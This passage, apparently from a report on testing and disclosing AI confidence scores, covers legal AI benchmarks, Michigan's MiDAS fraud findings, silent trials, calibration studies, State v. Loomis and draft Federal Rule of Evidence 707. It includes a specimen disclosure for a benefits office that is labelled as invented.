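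Thomson Reuters also said that its tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) describes those tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. That method is respectable, so the gap between 90% and the 42% found by Magesh and colleagues needs explaining. Leaving out incomplete answers raises Westlaw's result only to 56%. Trick questions don't explain the rest, because accuracy across the tools was highest on questions with false assumptions. The most likely remaining causes are harder questions and stricter grading. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and said their rates were not estimates for all legal queries.

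A law firm therefore can't tell from either figure how often the tool would be wrong on its own work. It could learn more by testing the tool on 100 recent research questions that its lawyers have already answered.

Later tests leave the question open. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) used 200 questions from large law firms, and independent graders did not know which product had written each answer. Three specialist products and ChatGPT were 78% to 81% accurate, and all four scored higher overall than lawyers working without generative AI. But Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. A vendor that expects a poor result has good reason to stay out, so the published average may overstate how well products on the market perform as a whole.

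*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's and Lexis+ AI's tools for comparing the law of all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI answered no too often and found only 29% of the provisions it should have found. How the user asked also mattered. When the researchers queried three states at a time instead of all 50, Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

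Their own research tool scored 83%, which rose to 92% after they found that government lawyers had missed many provisions when compiling the answer key. They did not fully correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. In a check of three questions, 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 apparent false positives were correct, as were 5 of Westlaw's 47, so both tools' official scores are somewhat too low. A deployer should expect some errors in its own answer key and have someone recheck a sample of the cases where the software and the key disagree.

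Demir's test, from October 2026, resembles the earlier one in which researchers removed the right answers from medical exam questions. Models had to choose which of five legal holdings a court had cited a case to support. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one in 1,670 of 5,314 questions and added a "none of these" option. Every model's accuracy fell, by 10 to 19 percentage points. When no holding was correct, six ordinary language models still chose one 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, the most cautious of four models built to return probabilities, did so 30% of the time, but it also wrongly answered "none" to 26% of the questions that had a correct holding. A firm that often researches unsettled law, where no authority may exist, should include questions with no correct holding in its test.

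### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS applied rules that people had written and did not learn from examples or attach a confidence score to its findings. It is still relevant because the agency relied on its output at scale without first establishing how often it was right for real claimants.

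The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of those were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applied to cases the computer system had decided. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in a further review, the agency had examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases by May 2017 and overturned 6,872 (47.5%). The two rates come from different reviews, and neither is the error rate for all 53,633 cases.

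In 72% of the reversals in the second review, the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The average is $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have had undeclared wages in all eight weeks. Averaging works for people with steady jobs, but the agency applied it to people claiming unemployment benefits, for whom it was least accurate because they had usually just lost a job.

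A fault in importing data also meant that the system often accused people without all the facts it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Testing the system on the agency's live data could have exposed this fault, which a test on complete, tidy records would have missed.

A reversal did not always prove that the claimant was innocent. When a finding depended on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often failed to do so. Some of those claimants may have been working, so the true error rate is uncertain. That doesn't excuse the original findings, because the agency lacked adequate evidence for them.

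The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency later announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. A small trial could have prevented most of the harm. If 93% of the automated findings were wrong, trained staff reviewing 30 of them before anyone received a notice would have overturned about 28.

### Running a silent trial

The usual way to test software locally without putting anyone at risk is a silent trial, in which the software processes live cases but the people making the decisions do not see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay. For six months and 1,052 admissions, the hospital stored each prediction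 where clinicians could not see it, then compared it with the child's actual stay.

Hiding the output keeps the software from influencing the result it is supposed to predict. In the four-site sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this problem and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version went live. This is only partly reassuring, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. They depended on those alerts, so a fully silent comparison was no longer feasible. A deployer should therefore run its trial before staff start using the software.

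*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals test and monitor AI, reports that silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance, so the office needs to write its own plan. The plan should set the software version, the threshold and the definition of a correct answer before the trial begins. Caseworkers would decide claims as they do now, while other staff would check a random sample of the hidden summaries against the files. As calculated earlier, measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 checks, ideally from 400 different files.

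The trial should also measure the work the software creates. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends estimating how often alerts will occur. If 600 of 1,000 summaries fall below the threshold and each check takes two hours, staff will need 1,200 hours. An office without that time will be tempted to lower the threshold later. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds that a silent trial should record missing data and how often the model is run on patients it was not built for. In the benefits office, the equivalents would be files the software can't open and files in a language it handles badly.

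A random sample will contain few cases from small groups. If 5% of files are handwritten, a sample of 400 will include only about 20. The office can draw an extra 200 handwritten files and weight the results by each group's share of all files. With an error rate of 6% for typed files and 20% for handwritten ones, the overall rate is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20%, or 6.7%. The office should act on the rate for handwritten files as well as the overall rate, perhaps by having staff read every handwritten file. Wong and colleagues checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that differences in performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group.

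### Testing again after an update

A trial result can go out of date when the model changes, even if the office's files stay the same. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found similarly mixed results for academic references. The share of fabricated references fell from 45% to 11% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% to 57% between two versions of Anthropic's Haiku.

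Published tests can't keep up with these changes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each evaluation of legal AI as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during their study. The purchase contract should therefore require the provider to announce any change to the model, its instructions or the way the score is calculated, and to keep the old version available until the office has tested the new one.

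Retesting can take less work than the first trial. Suppose the office runs the new version on the 400 summary lines it has already checked, and 350 have the same meaning as before. Staff need to read the files only for the other 50. They find that the new version corrected 30 errors, introduced 12 and gave a different wrong answer in 8. Accuracy has improved, but more errors could still get past staff. If the 30 corrected lines had low scores in the old version, staff would have caught those errors anyway. If the 12 new errors have scores above the threshold, staff will miss them. The office should also recalculate calibration for all 400 lines, because an update can change a line's score without changing its meaning.

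Each retest should include some new files, because the old cases do not reflect changes in the claims themselves, and the provider may have seen those cases, since the office has to send them to the provider's system. Between updates, the office can rerun about 50 stored questions every week to detect unannounced changes to the system, after measuring how much the answers vary by chance.

### When the truth arrives late or not at all

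Monitoring is harder because the office does not soon learn which summaries were wrong, but some warning signs are available at once. If the share of lines marked above 90% rises from 60% to 75% in a month, or more files arrive without hospital records, something has changed and the office should check a new sample. This kind of gradual change, known as drift, can make a score unreliable even when the software has not changed.

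Outcomes such as successful appeals may take a year to appear, so the office should compare groups of decisions at the same age. For example, appeals might have overturned 1% of last year's refusals after three months and 4% in the end. If they have overturned 2% of this January's refusals by April, the rate is twice last year's at the same age, even though it is below last year's final figure.

A harder problem is that if the office refuses a claim and the claimant doesn't appeal, nobody learns whether she was eligible. Michigan's state auditor found that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), but that rate covers only people who appealed. The auditor also found that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014, so many people could not appeal in time. A low number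 of appeals in such a system doesn't show that its decisions are sound.

Suppose the benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 claimants appeal and 40 win. Without more information, the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 4%, if only those 40 were wrong, to 99%, if only the 10 failed appeals were right. A random audit narrows this range. If experienced staff who do not know the original decision review 200 refusals and find 30 eligible claimants, those claimants get their benefits and the office can estimate its error rate at about 15%, with a likely range of 11% to 21%.

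The same gap affects the confidence score. In the earlier example, staff checked 600 low-scoring answers and found 220 errors, but nobody read the 400 answers with scores of 0.95. If the office audits a random 40 of them and finds 6 errors, each error represents 10, so the estimate is 60 errors in the 400. With so few audited cases, the true error rate could be from about 7% to 29%, so the office should combine several months of audits before it changes the threshold.

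Audits work only where someone can still establish the truth. Auditors should be able to record "cannot tell", since treating an employer's failure to reply as proof either way would repeat one of the difficulties in Michigan's review. In a hospital, doctors could read the records of randomly chosen patients who had no alert and no treatment for sepsis, although a record may lack the test that would have revealed the condition. No file can show whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

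If an office assigns claims to caseworkers at random and some approve more than others, it can use the outcomes of the extra approvals to estimate how claims that stricter caseworkers would have refused turn out. It can't learn this way about claims that every caseworker refuses, which may include the ones where staff trust the software most.

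## What to disclose, and how people use the scores they are shown

Trials and audits protect claimants only if the results reach people who can act on them. To judge whether a test was sound, regulators and auditors need the method, the data behind the calibration table, and the failures, including lines that received no score and versions that did badly. A caseworker handling a claim has no time to review all that, but needs to know what the score refers to, how often lines above the threshold are wrong, and which files to read whatever the score is. The claimant needs to know that the office used a score, what the score was, whether anyone checked the line, and how to object.

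Professionals repeatedly tell researchers that they want evidence that an AI system has been tested. Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* mentioned error rates, false positives, reproducibility and proper validation. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 25 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists said they would largely trust AI assessments, and some wanted proof that the system worked with their own clinic's equipment. These preferences don't show whether having such information improves people's decisions.

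### How people judge answers without a score

Most chatbot users see no score and have to guess the model's confidence from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this, using 301 participants and three models that are now old. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60.

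The other 179 people read explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". These phrases moved their estimates in the right direction. But longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them identify errors.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's token probability. People's estimates of the model's accuracy improved, but their own answers did not. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When people rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's on the same questions. The caseworker is better placed because she can open the file when a score is low.

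### When scores improve decisions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, give the clearest evidence that calibration matters to users. They asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photo showed. Each person first chose alone, then saw an AI suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average stated confidence differed among three groups of 42.

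| Average stated confidence | Adoption rate for the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy over choosing alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People gained most from the AI when its confidence matched its accuracy. When it didn't match, few people noticed, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

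In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters of those with inaccurate scores recognised the fault. But they also lost trust in the AI's suggestions, which were as accurate as before, and rejected good advice. Their final results did not improve significantly. A provider that knows its scores are too high should therefore recalibrate them rather than rely on a warning. The task was harmless and the participants were not professionals, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a benefits office.

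Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, ran a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists. Each checked 100 pictures of filled prescriptions alone and 100 with AI advice. Half saw the advice as check marks, and the other half also saw a histogram of the AI's predicted probabilities. The table converts the results into errors per 100 prescriptions, where 24 of the 100 prescriptions contained the wrong drug.

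| | Wrong drugs approved | Right drugs rejected | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4.5 | 4.1 | 91.3% |
| AI advice only | 2.3 | 3.5 | 94.2% |
| AI advice with histogram | 1.2 | 5.7 | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the histogram approved about half as many wrong drugs as those who saw only check marks, but their overall accuracy was slightly lower because they rejected more correct ones. Lester and colleagues reasonably prefer an unnecessary second check to a patient taking the wrong drug. But only about 1.5% of prescriptions in real pharmacies contain a dispensing error, so there would be far more extra rejections for each error caught than in the study. Their finding that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong drug is weak, since it rests on the difference between 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30.

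Some studies measure trust or confidence and leave out accuracy. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians trusted an AI's marking of scans more when they could see its uncertainty (3.8 out of 5, against 3.2) and reviewed the scans faster. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing people a forecast's uncertainty made them less confident in their decisions, and their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. Greater trust and faster review would be harmful if the physicians in the first study missed more errors, yet a vendor could cite that study's result as proof that its display works.

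Publishing a single accuracy figure may do little to help people use an AI's answers well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 37% alone and only 50% after seeing its answers, and explanations did not help. If the AI was as accurate as described, they would have scored about 76% by accepting every answer.

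### Citations can outweigh a person's own judgement

A score is rarely shown alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians dermatology questions to answer alone. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but they sometimes gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where a source did seem to support it.

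The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so those questions may have been harder. Even so, a page reference beside "No treatment for heart failure since 2023" might persuade a caseworker more than the percentage. A provider that shows page references should test how often the pages support the statements beside them.

### What *State v. Loomis* allowed

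The leading US case on a secret score in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which concerned COMPAS, the risk score in the dispute over racial fairness described earlier. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for his sentencing contained bar charts that rated him high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still used the scores to argue for a sentence, and the judge cited them among his reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

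Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated due process, partly because the developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighed the answers. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) rejected the argument and upheld the sentence. Under her opinion, judges may consider a COMPAS score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

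These limits are hard to apply, because a judge who finds that a defendant cannot live safely in the community has nearly decided to imprison him. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell whether a judge had considered the score or relied on it, because the judge can always list other reasons. In this case the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and Bradley concluded that the judge had given it "little or no weight".

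Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. Bradley did not decide this, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. She instead required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to list the limits on its use and warn judges that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
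- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions by the corrections department about treatment, supervision and parole.

### Whether the warnings work

A judge cannot learn from these warnings how often people with a given score reoffend. The warning about group data applies to any probability, so it is no particular reason to doubt COMPAS. Bradley mentioned more useful evidence in the opinion, a 2010 California study in which the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. A judge who knew that could have given the violence score less weight.

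A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), similarly argues that the warnings encourage doubt without indicating how much, and that most judges could not work out the right amount for themselves. Justice Abrahamson had admitted in her concurrence that the Wisconsin justices struggled to understand COMPAS, and they had refused a brief from Northpointe. The comment also predicts that a high score will act as an anchor, pulling a judge's estimate towards it even when the judge knows that the score is weak evidence. The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

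Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the Wisconsin warnings by showing 50 past cases with known outcomes to 878 Americans who had jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending, and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants did not become better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Simplifying the language made no real difference, and neither did telling participants that the machine's accuracy was low. Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, made people follow the advice less, but they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth.

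Judges might respond differently from jurors, and bail differs from sentencing. A written warning can help in ways the experiment did not measure, for example by giving a defence lawyer grounds to challenge a score, but it is poor protection if nobody does so. The result resembles the second experiment by Li and colleagues, in which people who learned of a fault in the scores began to reject good advice. An office should therefore back its warnings with enforced rules, for example by using software that won't let a caseworker accept a low-scoring line until she has opened the file.

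### Trade secrets and the right to contest

Bradley answered the secrecy complaint by saying that Loomis could check what went into the score. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could correct any mistakes or argue that other facts made the score misleading. Checking the answers would reveal a wrong arrest count, but not a formula that gives arrests too much weight.

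Northpointe has a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying its formula. A regulator can still require it to publish a table of how many people reoffended at each score, because the table would reveal very little about the formula. The *Harvard Law Review* comment suggests going further and excluding tools whose methods are secret. A blanket ban would exclude any secret tools that had tested well and still allow published formulas that had tested badly.

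Even a good test table doesn't show a defendant why his own score is high. He could learn more if he were entitled to a recalculation with a disputed answer changed. If reducing 12 arrests to 2 lowered his score from 9 to 4, he would know that the arrest record was worth contesting. The company could limit recalculations to his own record, so that nobody could reconstruct the formula by trying thousands of combinations. If he had reason to suspect that the program was faulty, an expert could examine it confidentially, as the New Jersey judges ordered for DNA software.

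For the benefits claimant, by contrast, secrecy about the use of the software is a greater obstacle than secrecy about its method, because she mainly needs to dispute the statement, not the score. A hospital letter from 2024 would disprove "No treatment since 2023", and she doesn't need to know how the software calculated 92%. But she won't know to send the letter unless the office tells her that the statement exists and affected her claim.

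### Numbers, words or colours

A number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, as Cybercheck's 93.13% did. Words avoid this, but one reader may take "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another 90%. Colour bands are quick to read, but like flags they fix the threshold for the user, and one band can combine lines with very different error rates. The COMPAS bar charts had a similar weakness, because a score from 1 to 10 doesn't show how many people with that score reoffend.

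None of the experiments described here compared numbers, words and colours on the same decisions, so choosing among them depends partly on reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that displaying certainty may have only a small effect by itself. About 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. A sensible display would therefore give the measured error rate and an instruction, such as "About 13 in 100 lines like this are wrong. Read the file." A provider could add words or colours if it defined each by a tested range.

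### A specimen disclosure

The office, the software and all the figures in this specimen are invented. Ranges are at 95% confidence.

**Part 1. For the regulator or auditor**

The office tested version 5.0 of its summary software in October 2026. It drew 1,224 summary lines at random, each from a different disability claim received between July and September. Two caseworkers who could not see the scores compared each line with the whole file, and a third settled disagreements. A line counts as wrong if the file does not support it. The table leaves out the 24 lines that the software did not score.

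| Score | Average score | Lines | Wrong | Error rate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95–100% | 97% | 500 | 15 | 3% | 2–5% |
| 80–94% | 88% | 400 | 52 | 13% | 10–17% |
| Below 80% | 66% | 300 | 111 | 37% | 32–43% |

- Discrimination: the AUROC across the three bands is 0.77. A constant score would give 0.50.
- Handwriting: among lines scored 95% or above, 9 of 460 from typed files were wrong (2%, range 1–4%), against 6 of 40 from handwritten files (15%, range 7–29%).
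- Omissions: caseworkers searched 100 of the files for important facts missing from the summary and found some in 7 (range 3–14%). The score does not cover omissions.
- Earlier failure: in August, 31 of 400 top-scoring lines from version 4.9 were wrong (8%). The office's limit is 5%, so it did not install that version.
- Records: the auditor may inspect every line, score, file and caseworker's mark.

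**Part 2. On the caseworker's screen**

| What you see | What to do | Lines wrong in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or above, typed file | You may accept the line | About 2 in 100 |
| 80–94% | Read the file | About 13 in 100 |
| Below 80% | Read the file | About 37 in 100 |
| No score | Read the file | Not measured |
| Any score, handwritten file | Read the file | About 15 in 100, even at 95% or above |

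The score applies to only one line of the summary. Reviewers should read the whole file before refusing a claim mainly because of one line, whatever its score.

**Part 3. In the claimant's decision letter**

We used software to summarise your medical records. One line of the summary affected our decision: "No treatment for heart failure since 2023." The software gave this line a score of 92%. In our test, about 13 in 100 lines with scores from 80% to 94% were wrong, so a caseworker read your whole file. She found no record of treatment after 2023, but a hospital may not have sent us everything.

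If you have had treatment since then, you can tell us where, or send us a letter or prescription. You can also ask for a different caseworker to review the decision, and for a free copy of the summary, its scores and the records we used. You have 60 days to contact us.

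## Rules for AI output offered in court

If a dispute over a benefit goes to court, the software's output may become evidence. Suppose the government sues the claimant in a US federal court to recover past payments, and offers the page that reads "No treatment for heart failure since 2023 (92% confident)". Its only witness is the caseworker, who can testify that she uploaded the file and printed the result. If a cardiologist had relied on the software to reach the same conclusion, Rule 702 would require the government to show that the method was probably reliable. Without an expert, it is unclear whether the government has to show this. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules drafted a new rule, Rule 707, to settle the question.

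### The gap in Rule 702

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), committee chair Judge Jesse Furman describes two ways around Rule 702. A party can present AI output through a lay witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works, or submit it with a certificate under Rule 902(13), which covers records generated by an electronic process. Other rules offer little protection. The hearsay rule is meant to let lawyers cross-examine whoever made a statement, but they cannot cross-examine software. Rule 901, on authentication, requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that an item is what the party claims it is.

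That can be very little evidence. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail was going missing posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own address and traced it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had done a test run by posting something to her brother, and it had arrived. The Eighth Circuit held that her testimony was enough under Rule 901. One success rules out only failure rates above 95%, by the bound given earlier for tests without an error. The ruling seems sensible for a familiar product, but the same reasoning would let the caseworker vouch for the 92% after checking a single line.

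A trial judge in New York was stricter in *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case. The government offered spreadsheets of messages from Sky, an encrypted phone service, with a certificate but no witness who understood how European investigators had captured and decrypted the messages. The judge ruled the spreadsheets inadmissible unless the government could show that they were accurate. In papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) considered in May, its reporter, Daniel Capra, discussed both cases. He thought it risky to leave such questions to the authentication rules, which are lenient and do not concern reliability.

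### How the text changed

The committee published a separate Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and redrafted it in May 2026. It decided against amending Rule 702 because it had just amended that rule in 2023 and thought a passage on machines would be out of place in a rule about all experts.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence that would be expert testimony if a witness gave it | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
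| Standard | Rule 702's four requirements, by reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | Not mentioned as a requirement | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the text | Required |
| Exception | "Simple scientific instruments", such as a thermometer | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |
| Definition | None | A machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define |

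The most important change concerns expert testimony. The August version of the rule did not favour calling an expert. In November 2025, the committee added a warning to the accompanying note that a party would find the standards difficult to meet without expert testimony. The redraft puts a presumption in favour of such testimony in the rule itself, where it binds judges.

The expert would have to satisfy the judge but need not appear before the jury. The committee therefore suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that AI output is reliable just because a machine produced it. An earlier draft also told jurors not to assume it was unreliable, but the committee dropped those words. Such an instruction may not help much, since similar warnings did not change the bail decisions of people with jury experience in a study by Engel and Grgić-Hlača.

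### What the government would have to show about the 92%

Rule 707 might not cover everything on the caseworker's page. Capra wrote that it would not apply to routine compilations of data that involve no evaluation, and the government could argue that a summary of a medical file is such a compilation. That argument is much weaker for the confidence percentage, because "92% confident" is a prediction about whether the line is right, and a human witness would need test results and some statistics to make that prediction.

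The draft note lists five matters that a judge would usually consider. The committee added the last three in May 2026.

| Consideration | What the government would need for the 92% |
| --- | --- |
| Data that represent the people in the case | Checked answers from files like the claimant's, including handwritten ones if hers is handwritten |
| Validation in similar circumstances | A calibration table from disability claims, with the error rate for lines scored near 92% |
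| Records, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output | The software version, the settings, the pages it read and any repeated answers behind the score |
| Independent evaluation, and access for evaluators and the opponent | A test by someone other than the provider, and a licence that lets her expert run the software |
| Enough information for the opponent | What a human expert would have to disclose, including how the test worked and where the software failed |

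Cybercheck would have done badly on records because it did not keep the data behind its percentages. The point about access addresses a problem Magesh and colleagues faced when Thomson Reuters refused three times to let them use its Westlaw tool. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who commented on the August version, wanted the note to mention tamper-evident records that would reveal missing or altered inputs. Such records would help if the benefits software silently skipped pages it could not read.

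The list was not written for confidence scores, and a judge could apply it to the wrong claim. An excellent independent study that found 95% of summary lines correct would support the summaries but not the scores beside them. A judge should also ask how often lines scored near 92% are correct. That figure bears more directly on the draft rule's fourth requirement, that the evidence reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case.

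A reliable score can also be attached to an unreliable line. If the score is perfectly calibrated, 8% of lines marked 92% are wrong, and a judge might think that too many for a fact on which the case depends. The government could answer that jurors will see the 92% and can allow for the risk, but it could not give that answer if it showed them only "No treatment for heart failure since 2023" without the percentage.

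### When a low error rate can replace an explanation

Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer. Under the draft note, if a process cannot be explained, a judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The committee attributes the difficulty to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". This is misleading, because a language model is hard to explain even if nothing in it has changed since its training.

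Legal scholars disagree about whether testing is enough. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whose 2024 article Capra excerpted for the committee, argue that *Daubert* requires judges to assess the method as well as its results. They would exclude output from systems whose reasoning a judge cannot follow. One of their examples is a program that appeared to distinguish huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the pictures.

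Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, in a 2025 article that Capra also excerpted, would accept good independent tests in place of a full explanation. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Would you rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or a well-maintained one that has completed 100 flights safely but has no such explanation? Most people would choose the second. But testing can replace an explanation only if there is enough of it, and 100 safe flights rule out only crash rates above about 3%, which is far more than any airline would accept.

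The test conditions must also resemble those of the case. Suppose snow appears in 95% of the husky pictures and 5% of the wolf pictures, and the program calls every snowy picture a husky. It would be 95% accurate on equal numbers of each animal from that collection, but only 50% accurate if all the animals were standing in snow. An expert who could explain the program would have spotted the fault without a new test. Without an explanation, the main protection is the requirement of validation in similar circumstances, so a judge who accepts a low error rate instead should apply that requirement strictly.

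The committee does not define a "low" error rate. A single number would be hard to defend for all kinds of evidence, but the party offering the output should at least have to give both the observed rate and the upper bound. Feigenson and Carney thought that nobody had yet published tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

### Objections and replies

Capra counted 59 comments on the August version. Three gave it unqualified support, 27 supported it subject to revisions and 27 opposed it.

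Many objected that "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. Some lawyers feared that it would cover emails and electronic data recordings, and several found "simple scientific instruments" too vague. Capra replied that the rule would apply only to output that amounts to expert opinion, which excludes an ordinary email. The committee still changed the wording to "artificial intelligence". The new definition may also be disputed. It could cover a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which many people would not call AI because it applied rules that people had written, since the system made decisions. Covering such systems would be sensible, because the rules in MiDAS produced thousands of unsupported fraud findings. It is less clear whether the definition covers DNA software that calculates a likelihood ratio, which is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision.

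A more serious objection was that the rule would help parties avoid using experts. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, praised the rule's goals but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents the defence side in civil litigation, wanted the rule to presume that machine opinions need an expert, and pointed out that cautions in a committee note cannot override the rule's text. Waters Kraus, a law firm, also thought the rule would encourage parties to rely on AI without a sponsoring expert.

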